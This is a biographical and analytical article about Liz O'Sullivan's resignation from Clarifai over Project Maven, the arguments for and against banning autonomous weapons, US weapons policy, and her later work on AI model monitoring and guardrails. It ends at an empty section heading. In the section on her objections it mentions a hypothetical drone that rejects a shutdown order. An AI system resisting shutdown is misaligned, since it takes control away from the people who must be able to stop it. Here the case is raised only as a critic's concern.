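# Liz O'Sullivan: her resignation from Clarifai and her work on autonomous weapons, AI monitoring and AI policy

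## The dispute at Clarifai over Project Maven

Liz O'Sullivan is an American technology executive and campaigner on artificial intelligence. In January 2019 she resigned from Clarifai, a New York company that makes image-recognition software, after its founder and chief executive, Matt Zeiler, told staff that its technology would probably end up in autonomous weapons. She made her reasons public and began working with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Since then she has co-founded Arthur, which monitors AI models in use, and Vera, which built software to make AI models follow a customer's rules. She was also technology director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy and civil rights group, and a member of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president and federal government.

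### Project Maven and the human in the loop

In 2017 the Pentagon had far more drone video than its analysts could watch. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a team working around the clock could get through only a fraction of what one drone's sensors recorded. That April the deputy defense secretary, Bob Work, launched Project Maven to speed up the department's use of machine learning, according to Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education. Maven's first task was to apply computer vision to drone footage from the campaign against the Islamic State group. The software picked out people and vehicles so that analysts could find the relevant footage. In that form Maven did not carry out attacks, and people still decided how to act on what the software found.

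An autonomous weapon, or lethal autonomous weapons system, selects and attacks targets without a human approving each attack. Much of the argument about such weapons concerns the human's role. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, a person supervises the machine, and an attack goes ahead unless someone stops it in time. In the essay she published after resigning, the ACLU's *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company’s Work* (2019), O'Sullivan gave the example of an autonomous Israeli drone of the Harpy line that searches for enemy radar signals and dives into the source.

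Object detection has both civilian and military uses. Cade Metz of the New York Times, in a report reprinted in *Is Ethical Artificial Intelligence Even Possible?* (Low, 2019), gave the example of software that can identify designer handbags for a shop or targets for a drone. Critics of Maven worried about how little separated the two uses. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) wrote an open letter supporting protesters at Google, another Maven contractor. In it, ICRAC pointed to reports that the Pentagon planned to put image analysis on the drones themselves, including armed ones. A drone that analyses images on board can in principle work without a video link to a human operator, and therefore without the operator, so a person stays in the loop only if policy requires it.

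### The closed room

O'Sullivan joined Clarifai early in 2017. UNC Alumni, her university's alumni association, gives her title as director of customer solutions, while the Nobel Women's Initiative calls her head of data operations and other sources say she was in charge of image annotation. At a startup, these may all have been parts of one job. She explained the product to customers, and in an interview with Julia Angwin (2021) for The Markup, she said her team collected and labelled the images used to train Clarifai's models. That work showed her how the models failed. When one misidentified a baby as a bicycle, she said, none of the developers could tell her why.

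The Pentagon hired Clarifai for Maven in the summer of 2017. According to Bloomberg's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy*, the contract was much larger than any deal with a commercial client, and it came in a year of slow sales. Amy Liu, an employee on the project, later said it was worth $7 million for six months; Clarifai would not comment on the figure. About ten people worked on the project. O'Sullivan, who did not, remembers a closed door, a blocked window, cameras in the ceiling, and colleagues who no longer came to lunch. Some years earlier the staff had discussed whether to accept pornography companies and the military as customers, and three people told Bloomberg that the company had decided against both. Zeiler agreed that the discussions took place but said he had never ruled out military work.

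Zeiler and some of his former staff also disagree about what the people in the room knew. "We got briefed before even writing a single line of code," he told NPR in a report KQED published as *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons*, and he said he had briefed everybody he asked to take part. One employee who worked directly on the project, and who asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation, told NPR that many in the room were not entirely clear about what the technology was for. Three former employees told Bloomberg that Zeiler did not at first fully explain the project even to the people doing it. Both accounts could be true if the briefings covered the task (finding objects in aerial images) but were vague about its purpose. As for everyone else, Zeiler said the company had "broadly disclosed" the project as a government initiative, which is some way short of telling them that they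 worked for a supplier to a military drone programme.

The secrecy ended in June 2018, after Liu complained to the Defense Department that Clarifai had suffered a security breach and then spoke to Wired. Axios' *AI company working on DOD project reportedly breached* (2018) summarised the allegation that someone in Russia had hacked the company, which did not immediately inform the Pentagon. Zeiler denied the breach on 13 June in a blog post, Clarifai's *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018), writing that an untargeted bot had reached one isolated research server and touched no data, algorithms or code. He defended the contract, writing that Clarifai's contribution was intended to save the lives of soldiers and civilians, and that the company was supplying the same software that any developer could use. He added that the capabilities would also serve disaster response and search and rescue.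 According to Zeiler, every member of the project team knew the nature of the work, and two who wanted to leave it had moved to other projects.

He planned to take on government work beyond Maven. In the same post, he announced a Washington office, and later in 2018 he set up a subsidiary, Neural Net One, solely for government work. He also promised a manager who would make sure that all of Clarifai's projects were ethically sound. O'Sullivan was the company's original choice for ethics adviser, but the position never materialised.

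### The letter, the meeting and the resignation

By the end of 2018 O'Sullivan had been trying for some time to limit whom Clarifai sold to and which Pentagon projects it took on. She spent weeks on a letter to Zeiler and sent it on the night of 16 January 2019, to him and to the whole staff. (Metz's report places it in late January, on a company message board.) She wrote it on behalf of a group of employees, and it ran to three pages. From the passages that reporters quoted and from her own later accounts, she put these questions and requests to him:

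- Would Clarifai's technology go into weapons?
- Would he tell the staff who the customers were, and vet how they used the product? Did the company care if somebody used it to hurt people?
- Could Clarifai, or any private company, even know whether the military would combine its aerial object recognition with drones able to kill without a human in the loop?
- Would he sign the Future of Life Institute's pledge against lethal autonomous weapons?
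- Would he commit to a series of ethical measures, as AP (2019) put it, and define the company's ethics clearly for the public?

O'Sullivan seems to have combined two documents in her accounts of the pledge. In her essay she dates it to 2014 and credits Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk with leading it, while in the Nobel Women's Initiative interview she dates a similar letter to 2012. Neither date fits. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Hawking and Musk signed that letter, which did not commit its signatories to anything. In July 2018, four months after Hawking's death, the institute published a pledge whose signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous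 weapons. Over 3,100 people and 244 organisations had signed it by the time of Bloomberg's report later that year. The 2018 pledge is almost certainly the one she presented to Zeiler. Signing it would have meant accepting a limit on his own company's business, which the 2015 letter did not require.

About a week after the letter, Zeiler called a companywide meeting. He said that Clarifai was too small for internal ethics officers and that its technology would one day contribute to autonomous weapons. O'Sullivan resigned the next day.

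O'Sullivan gave a stronger account of what Zeiler conceded in her ACLU essay than she gave NPR. She wrote in the essay that he was "totally willing to sell autonomous weapons technology to our government", but told NPR that he had called such a use likely, which is close to what he says himself. He told NPR that Clarifai would not be building missiles, but he said of its technology, "I do think it will make its way into autonomous weapons" through the Pentagon and other contractors. Predicting that others will use a product in weapons is different from offering to sell it for that purpose. Still, he made the prediction, kept selling, and refused to sign the pledge, so her reading is not unfair. He had also more or less answered her question about what a supplier can know, since he expected the technology to end up in weapons that Clarifai itself would not build.

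Zeiler thought this outcome was good. He argued that autonomous weapons would be more accurate than weapons under human control, and so would cause fewer civilian deaths and friendly-fire incidents. Soldiers have a mission either way, he said, and better technology would help them carry it out and come home. He told NPR that "in the worst case" there might be a human life at the other end, but that the target would often be a weapons cache with nobody near it, or a bridge. He also said that countries like China were already doing this and that the United States needed to step up.

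Even if he was right about the software, its accuracy doesn't on its own justify removing the person who approves each attack. Better object detection helps that person as much as it helps a machine that needs no approval, so it is a reason to buy Clarifai's product and keep the human in the loop. Removing the person requires another reason, such as speed or an enemy who jams the video link. O'Sullivan set out the jamming argument in her essay before giving her reasons for a ban.

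That essay, which the ACLU published on 6 March 2019, is easily confused with the January letter. Angwin, for example, writes that O'Sullivan called for autonomous weapons to be "banned to the same degree as biological ones" in a "public letter", but those words come from the essay. In the letter, the employees had taken nearly the opposite position on government regulation. They were unsure that it was the answer, and they put the immediate responsibility on the company. "Regulation slows progress," they wrote, and Clarifai should be "ethical enough to be trusted to make this technology on our own". Seven weeks later, O'Sullivan was asking for an international ban and refusing to work for any company that took part in Maven. The group's letter may never have given her full view, but the simpler explanation is that she changed her position after seeing how the company responded when asked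 to govern itself.

### Whether such protests change companies

The protest had no visible effect on Clarifai's business. The company later signed a research agreement with the US Army on data labelling, which it announced as part of its long service to defence and intelligence agencies. In April 2025 Clarifai (2025) reported a contract with the Air Force Research Laboratory to identify and label objects in full motion video automatically, which is very nearly Maven's original task. HigherGov's federal contracts database entry *Purchase Order FA864926P0013* (2026) lists another order from the same laboratory, placed in March 2026, for imagery analysis. It is worth up to $1.25 million and runs to December 2027. If Liu's figure for Maven is right, the 2026 order brings in about a twentieth as much per month as Maven did.

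In May 2026 Zeiler and Clarifai's core engineering and research team joined the cloud company Nebius, which also licensed Clarifai's newer software for running AI models. Both Nebius (2026) and Clarifai said the licence excludes the older computer vision models and everything tied to Clarifai's US government and defence programmes. Clarifai therefore kept its defence business but lost the founder who had built it up and most of its senior engineers.

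The protest at Google is usually cited as one that worked, though the weapons pledge that followed it lasted less than seven years. Several thousand employees demanded that Google leave Maven, some resigned, and by June 2018 the company had said it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Peter Asaro, a professor at The New School who had helped write the ICRAC letter, criticized the principles in Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons*. He objected that they ruled out only surveillance that violates international norms, when states dispute what those norms are. Google deleted the weapons pledge in February 2025. That July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with leading AI companies (CDAO, 2025). Google Cloud welcomed its own, worth up to $200 million, as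 a sign of a stronger partnership with the Pentagon.

Differences in staffing and money help explain why Google gave way in 2018 and Clarifai did not. Thousands of Google employees protested, and they had skills that competitors wanted. Clarifai had perhaps a hundred employees, and those who opposed Maven told Bloomberg they could not say how many colleagues agreed with them. Money mattered at least as much. The Pentagon had set aside $16 million for all of Maven in fiscal 2018, a trivial sum for Google, but the Maven contract was Clarifai's largest. One former employee called it a lifeline, though Zeiler disputed the word. The Pentagon could also turn to another supplier if one withdrew. Sean Alger, who ran Neural Net One, said Google's backing out "only increases my chances of success".

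Protests at other companies have brought smaller concessions. AP reported that Salesforce set up an office for the ethical use of technology after talks with its employees, while Microsoft's chief executive responded to demands to drop an immigration-enforcement contract by explaining what the contract covered.

OpenAI's case is harder to interpret. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over its agreement with the Pentagon. She accepted that AI has a role in national security, but thought the company had deliberated too little about domestic surveillance and about weapons that kill without human authorisation. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI had written bans on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance into its Pentagon work, and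 that Zier, who came from the Pentagon, was in charge of the limits. These bans resemble the kind of concession O'Sullivan wanted from Zeiler, but Kalinowski's resignation cannot have produced them, because OpenAI had announced similar bans with the agreement itself, before she left. The company has meanwhile moved further into defence. It hired Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned as Army secretary, and Rogelberg's *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (2026) describes the hire as part of a wider shift of resources towards military projects.

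None of these protests slowed Maven. Palantir, the data-analysis company, now supplies the project's main product, the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up targeting. In 2024 a five-year contract extended the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Pentagon officials told a conference that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The contract ceiling is above $1 billion, and in March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that the system become a permanent budgeted programme by the end of the fiscal year. Poland signed a contract for the system in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

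In 2019 the Pentagon maintained that it had not used AI from Google or Clarifai for offensive purposes. Seven years later its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. O'Sullivan had written that Maven might be only about "counting things", as the Pentagon claimed, or might be a targeting system for autonomous drones, and that a tech worker had no way to tell. Maven did become a targeting system, but it is unclear whether any weapon it serves is autonomous, because Stanley's figure does not show whether a person approved each strike or how closely anyone could review 340 in a day. The figure also does not test Zeiler's forecast, which was about accuracy and civilian deaths.

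## The case for and against banning autonomous weapons

Zeiler expected autonomous weapons to kill fewer civilians, but that is only one question in the debate over banning them. In her ACLU essay, O'Sullivan fairly presented the military's case for the weapons. A remote drone pilot relies on video that travels halfway around the world. If the video drops for a few seconds, the target may get away, and if the enemy jams the signal, the pilot is useless. Software can also watch for threats over a far larger area than people can. Russia and China are working on the technology anyway.

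Supporters also argue that autonomous weapons can be more accurate, and the US government now makes a broad version of this claim. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump wrote that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". He was writing about military AI in general, including a lot of software that doesn't select targets.

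### Jamming, rivals and weapons already in use

The war in Ukraine has tested the jamming argument. Many drones there carry software that locks on to a target the operator has chosen and steers the final approach without a link to the operator. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. A person still picks the target, so these drones are not autonomous weapons in the sense at issue here. Both armies also fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming cannot affect. Jamming is therefore a good reason to automate the final approach, but it justifies automating the choice of target only where a drone must fly beyond the reach of any link and find something nobody has yet seen.

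O'Sullivan answered the point about rivals later in 2019, in an opinion piece for NBC titled *The killer robots are coming. Here's our best shot at stopping them*. She wanted a UN-enforced ban and research into countermeasures, so that a state that broke the ban would gain little. Vision models recognise only what resembles their training images, and researchers can fool them with small changes to a picture. Her suggestions of hiding tanks under reflective confetti or covering sand with purple AstroTurf are playful, but they exploit a real weakness. However, an enemy can retrain its models on pictures of confetti, and a weapon that fails to recognise a tank is still dangerous because it may mistake something else for one.

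She also wrote that such weapons already existed and that armies were using them. Her example was an Israeli radar-hunting drone that she called the "Harpy 2 drone (or Harop)", but her description better fits the original Harpy. The Harpy's operators choose the search area and the types of radar to target, and the drone then finds and attacks a transmitter without further approval. Its successor, the Harop, can also home in on radar, but it has a camera and a data link that let an operator pick the target and call off the attack. Neither drone has to distinguish combatants from civilians, which is the task that worries her most.

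In her 2021 interview with Angwin, O'Sullivan cited a "supposed" first use of autonomous mode in Libya and said that Turkey had deployed the drones against retreating militia soldiers. Her source was evidently a UN panel of experts' March 2021 report on fighting in 2020. Forces of the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli had pursued retreating troops with drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that any of them had attacked in that mode, or that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, and the manufacturer said an operator has to approve each strike.

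The evidence is still thin. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but that nobody has deployed them widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

### Accuracy and scale

When Angwin suggested that people already miss their targets and machines might do better, O'Sullivan called this a "faith-based argument". She had seen no evidence that computers identify human qualities better than people do, and she pointed out that drone images are small and very low-resolution. This answer is weaker than it looks, because a human pilot has to judge from the same images. She also argued that scale matters, because even if software is slightly more accurate, an army would send a thousand drones at a time.

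Autonomous weapons could make fewer mistakes per attack than people and still do more harm, if they carried out more attacks. As an invented example, suppose that people approve 50 attacks and 2% hit the wrong target. The expected number of wrong attacks is 50 × 0.02 = 1. If machines had an error rate of 1% but carried out 1,000 attacks, the expected number would be 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. At these error rates, machines would do more harm than the 50 human-approved attacks once they carried out more than 100.

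But the comparison assumes that autonomy causes the extra 950 attacks. If the army would have carried out all 1,000 anyway, human approval would have led to 20 wrong attacks and the machines to ten. So the dispute depends less on error rates than on whether cheap autonomous weapons lead armies to attack more often, and nobody has good data on that.

The example also leaves out how many people each wrong attack kills, what the correct attacks achieve, whether an error rate measured in tests would hold in battle, and how mistakes cluster. A thousand drones running the same software share its faults, so many could make mistakes in the same operation. An average error rate of 1% could mean about ten wrong attacks in every operation, or none in nine operations and 100 in the tenth.

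Scale can also make human approval ineffective. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources said that it was wrong about 10% of the time and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database. If the sources are right, a person approved every attack but made little difference. That would support O'Sullivan's argument about scale, but it would also mean that requiring human approval may not protect anybody.

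### Her six objections

O'Sullivan's essay gives six reasons for a ban, beginning with accidents. Every recognition model has an error rate, and face recognition often does worse on people with darker skin, who would therefore be at greater risk. At Clarifai, each correction to a model exposed a new, unexpected failure. Camera angle, light or weather alone could cause a model to make mistakes. She also imagined a solar-powered drone that rejects a shutdown order.

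The Pentagon's response is to test the weapons and limit their use. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires realistic trials against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for further instructions. Those limits address the risk of a runaway drone reasonably well. They help less with mistaken identity, because no test range contains everything a weapon's camera will encounter in a war.

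Hacking worries her because a weapon that can receive commands, even an order to switch off, gives an intruder a way in. An enemy could disable a whole swarm or turn it on its owners. One objection is that remotely piloted drones are more exposed because they need a constant link. Removing an autonomous weapon's link closes that route, but then nobody can recall the weapon, and the risk of accidents grows. An enemy may not even need to break in. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into harming allies or civilians, so that host countries restrict or withdraw American access to their bases.

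Her third objection is that even a model's programmers often cannot say why it reached a result. If a weapon kills the wrong person, investigators may find no explanation that a court or the victim's family could accept, and no way to prevent the next mistake. Defenders can answer that the commander who launched the weapon remains responsible, and that soldiers' own explanations are often unreliable. The directive also requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, but requiring this does not give them a way to do it. And it is harder to hold commanders responsible for failures they could not have foreseen.

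O'Sullivan's argument about moral context is stronger. Software can detect a person with a weapon, but it cannot determine whether someone forced that person to carry it. A soldier might notice and hold fire. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could in time behave better than frightened soldiers, because they feel no fear or anger and need not shoot first to save themselves. His argument is strongest where the rules are clear and the target is easy to recognise, whereas O'Sullivan is concerned with decisions that depend on somebody's intentions. Her objection has little force against a weapon that attacks only radars or missiles, so it supports a ban on targeting people better than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

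O'Sullivan argues that autonomous weapons will react to one another faster than anybody can follow, and that people will press a button, watch, and work out afterwards what happened. She also imagines millions of tiny 3D-printed robots overwhelming a city in minutes. She does not account for batteries, range, explosives or delivery, and the scenario fits badly with her view that confetti could defeat the targeting software. A plainer and more troubling possibility is that two automated forces turn a false alarm into an exchange of fire before either government understands it. But some defences need machine speed, because a person who had to approve every shot at a salvo of incoming rockets would be too slow. O'Sullivan would exempt rocket defences from a ban, though for other reasons.

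Her last objection is escalation, because governments that risk no soldiers will find it easier to go to war, and distance will make killing easier for those who order it. Cruise missiles and piloted drones already have both effects, and keeping one's own soldiers alive is good in itself. The new effect of autonomy is to allow more attacks, because the number of available crews no longer limits how often a fleet can attack.

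To show that people find it hard to kill, she cites S.L.A. Marshall's *Men Against Fire* for the claim that over 70% of bullets in the Second World War "were not aimed with the intent to kill". Marshall, a US Army historian, actually claimed that no more than about a quarter of the men in a typical engagement fired at all. Even that is doubtful. The historian Roger Spiller reported in 1988 that he could find no sign of supporting statistics in Marshall's notebooks, and an officer who had sat in on Marshall's interviews did not remember him asking whether the men had fired. The argument about distance does not depend on this figure.

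### The treaty she wanted

After leaving Clarifai, O'Sullivan joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that had 130 member groups in 60 countries when the Nobel Women's Initiative interviewed her. She went to Geneva with its delegation in 2019 and spoke at the UN, her first public speech on the subject. Disarmament specialists took her to meet diplomats and their staff, and she explained to them how the models work and fail. She had been shocked to hear American delegates say that AI-powered warfare could be safe and reliable. She also joined ICRAC, the experts' group behind the open letter on Maven, alongside Peter Asaro and the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

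In her 2019 essay, O'Sullivan called for an outright ban. By 2021 she was describing narrower restrictions, which she called "sort of the bare minimum" after much negotiation. States would keep meaningful human control over force in all contexts and would not use autonomous weapons against people or in inhabited areas. She also opposed drone attacks that rely on face recognition, identity or ethnicity. Rocket defence systems would stay legal because they are stationary, don't target individuals and work under close supervision. She described that supervision as a human in the loop, although a person who watches an automatic defence and can stop it is on the loop.

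These proposals meet several of her objections without banning every autonomous weapon. They might allow a Harpy that attacks a remote radar station, if choosing the area and the type of radar counts as meaningful control. States do not agree on what "meaningful control" means, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

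Enforcement is the hardest problem. O'Sullivan told the Nobel Women's Initiative that a treaty would have to be auditable and enforceable, but the same drone can attack with or without a person's approval, depending on its software. Inspecting the drone would reveal little, and its owner could change the software afterwards. She wants autonomous weapons banned like biological ones, but the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining it. The treaty did help make biological weapons disreputable, which may be the most that a ban on autonomous weapons could do at first.

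States discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which O'Sullivan credited with banning blinding lasers and cluster munitions. A CCW protocol did ban blinding lasers in 1995, but supporters of a cluster munitions ban negotiated a separate treaty outside the CCW and adopted it in 2008. That treaty would have been a useful precedent for her, since she told Angwin that the campaign was beginning to consider routes outside the CCW. However, the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022.

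The CCW works by consensus, so one country can block any agreement. Before a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to a Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The compromise of 21 November gives experts two years to develop rules, which could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). ABC News reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had hoped for a legally binding deal in 2026. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate".

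### What American policy requires

O'Sullivan wrote in 2019 that official policy required a human in the loop for every decision to kill, with a loophole through which the Pentagon could approve an autonomous weapon. The policy had no such requirement. The version then in force, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012, amended 2017), required weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The process for approving weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, which she described as a loophole, was the policy's main procedure. Her account was more accurate by 2021, when she told Angwin that the supposed prohibitions were "merely cosmetic".

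The January 2023 version kept that approach. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it does not prohibit any particular weapon. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they are fielded. The deputy defense secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against incoming attacks are exempt if they target only objects. O'Sullivan wanted a similar exemption for rocket defence, but only for stationary systems.

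Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. The reviews are more than "cosmetic" because they give officials two chances to stop a bad weapon, but outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are. The Pentagon refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon with DefenseScoop (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

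The 2023 wording may not last, or may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered an update within 90 days, along with faster adoption of AI across national security. A week later, Gallego warned in a letter that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would write the existing standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", into law. That would stop a defense secretary from deleting the phrase, but the bill would not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack.

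The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the command's start date. Its mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. The plan does not itself remove human approval of attacks, since an unmanned drone can still wait for it. But it brings closer the large fleets that O'Sullivan warned about, and somebody will have to decide how many of their attacks a person can realistically review. The command needs authority from Congress, though according to the memo the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. On the current schedule, the command will start operating about a year before the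 Geneva experts' two years are up.

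## Monitoring and guardrails: what Arthur and Vera built

O'Sullivan wanted governments to forbid some uses of AI, but she spent most of the years after Clarifai helping companies use it. She told Carolina Alumni she worried that they deploy it with "their fingers crossed". She thought a company could do better by measuring how its models behave in use and controlling their inputs and outputs. At Arthur she sold software that monitors a customer's models and raises an alert when they go wrong. The software she sold at Vera sits between people and models and can block a request or an answer.

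"You cannot ever cure a model of bias," O'Sullivan told Aatresh and Hoffer in *Artificial Intelligence's Past, Present, and Future*. She said the bare minimum in high-risk uses is to check regularly whether the world has changed while the algorithm has stayed the same.

But such tools also make risky deployment easier to sell. A bank that hesitates to let a model decide on loans may go ahead once it has bought a monitoring dashboard, even if nobody checks it.

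### How Arthur measured models

Adam Wenchel, Arthur's chief executive, had encountered the problem at Capital One. According to his investor Index Ventures, his team there built a system to monitor the bank's models for bias and other failures. He started Arthur in 2018 with John Dickerson, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. O'Sullivan, who was at Clarifai until January 2019, joined later but is considered a co-founder. Accounts differ on the fourth founder. Work-Bench's *Bringing Trust and Transparency To ML*, an investor's launch post, lists Priscilla Alexander, a colleague of Wenchel's from Capital One, while a 2020 press release from Arthur lists Keegan Hines.

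Arthur launched in December 2019 with $3.3 million in seed funding and ten employees (Glover, 2019, *AI Monitoring Platform Arthur Launches With $3.3M in Seed Funding*). O'Sullivan ran the commercial side. The company raised another $15 million a year later, and she left in May 2021.

A team usually tests a model before release on examples it kept out of the training data, but those tests show little about how the model will perform a year later. Monitoring software records the model's inputs and outputs after release and compares them with a baseline, usually the training data.

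Drift is a change in the data a model receives. Suppose that 10% of a lender's applicants were self-employed when it built its credit model, and 30% are now. One common measure, the population stability index, multiplies each category's change in share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, then adds up the results. Here it equals (0.30 − 0.10) × ln(0.30/0.10) + (0.70 − 0.90) × ln(0.70/0.90), or about 0.27. Analysts often treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift, so the software would send an alert.

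Despite the alert, the model may still judge self-employed people perfectly well. Drift is useful mainly because it shows up early, whereas to measure accuracy the lender needs to know who repaid, which can take years. The lender also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. A model can get worse without any drift in its inputs, for instance if a recession makes the same sort of applicant more likely to default.

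The pandemic demonstrated on a large scale why AI models need monitoring. Wenchel said in AlleyWatch's *Arthur Raises $15M for its AI Monitoring Solution* that the shift in consumer habits had "wreaked havoc" on models trained on older data. He also said Arthur's revenue had grown 300% in six months, but did not give the starting figure.

The software looks for bias by comparing results between groups. Suppose the lender approves 42% of applicants from one group and 60% from another. The ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. Under federal hiring guidelines from 1978, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines don't cover loans, but the arithmetic is the same.

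A ratio of 0.70 is a reason to investigate, but it does not show whether the model is treating similar applicants differently or whether the groups differ in income and debt (which may themselves reflect past discrimination). If there were few applicants, the gap could be due to chance. The lender could also raise the ratio to 0.80 without approving anyone else from the first group, by cutting the second group's approval rate from 60% to 52.5%.

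The group labels may be wrong too. *Feedback on Draft NIST Special Publication 1270* (O'Sullivan, 2021), a letter to the US standards agency NIST, warned that companies often lack data on race and estimate it from surnames and census data. Errors in these estimates can reverse the finding. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, with the same approval rates as before. If the software puts ten approved members of the second group into the first, and ten refused members of the first into the second, the measured rates become 52% for the first group and 50% for the second. The group that did worse now appears to do slightly better, even though 90% of the labels are right. O'Sullivan recommended reporting how uncertain each bias figure is.

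Bias-correction toolkits from IBM, Microsoft and Amazon often "do not work in practice", according to the letter, and neither vendors nor the government had said what to do once somebody finds bias. O'Sullivan signed it four months after leaving a company that sold bias detection. Detection can still be useful, since a lender can withdraw a bad model or send its cases to a person, but monitoring software can't make those decisions for the lender's managers.

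### The Air Force as a customer

In her 2019 essay, O'Sullivan refused to work for companies that gave dual-use research to the Pentagon. Nine months later, Work-Bench's launch post named the US Air Force and Harvard as customers using Arthur's product "today". The Air Force was also on the customer list that AlleyWatch published in December 2020, when O'Sullivan was still at Arthur.

Arthur's larger military agreement came after O'Sullivan had left. In February 2022 Arthur (2022) announced that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) had selected it for a $249 million testing and evaluation programme. JAIC made blanket purchase agreements with 79 vendors under the programme. Each agreement had a ceiling of up to $15 million and only set the terms for later orders. Arthur also said it had already worked with the Air Force, Army, Navy and intelligence agencies, but gave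 no dates, so some of that work may have begun while O'Sullivan was there.

Neither Arthur nor its investors said in these announcements which Air Force models the software monitored or what the Air Force paid. The software could have monitored a model that forecasts demand for spare parts or one that picks vehicles out of drone video. A drift check works much the same way on either, which makes monitoring a dual-use technology.

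A fair defence of the sale is that Arthur was supplying a tool for finding faults, and anyone who fears unreliable military AI has reason to want it tested. Taken literally, O'Sullivan's refusal covered research, not monitoring software. But her reason for refusing was that a tech worker can't know what the military will do with a general-purpose tool, and that was as true at Arthur as at Clarifai. Commanders will also use a targeting model more if it passes its checks. O'Sullivan remained opposed to the weapons themselves, and after leaving Arthur she told Aatresh and Hoffer that a fully autonomous killing machine was a "dystopian scenario" that people could avoid by not arming robots.

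### From Parity to Vera

O'Sullivan left Arthur to run Parity. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, founded Parity in November 2020 to help companies audit their own models. Two months later Twitter hired Chowdhury's team, and the company re-incorporated under new leadership, according to Tech Brew (2021). The University of Washington's *Responsible AI Systems & Experiences (RAISE)* (2021) dates the announcement of O'Sullivan's takeover to June 2021. Under her, Parity worked on finding the fairest and most accurate version of a given model. It also audited other companies' products, and in November 2022 it finished a bias audit of hiring tools made by Beamery, a recruitment software company, according to Computer Weekly.

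Vera was probably Parity under a new name, and it soon had a new product. Parsers VC, a startup database, gives Vera's founding year as 2021, when O'Sullivan was running Parity. An early post on Vera's blog described it as an AI governance platform that helps companies comply with regulations, which is close to Parity's business. O'Sullivan's biography in Vera's *About Us* mentions Arthur but not Parity. None of this proves that the two were legally one company. If they were, the name changed between the Beamery audit and October 2023, when Vera announced $2.7 million in funding. Her co-founder at Vera was Justin Norman, a former Marine officer who had run data science at Yelp.

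By then many companies wanted to use models that write text. O'Sullivan had already written a TechCrunch article in 2020 on how GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, could go wrong. Text is harder to monitor than loan decisions because there is often no single right answer to compare it with, and one bad reply can cause harm long before any average changes. A guardrail instead checks each exchange as it happens.

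### One request through Vera

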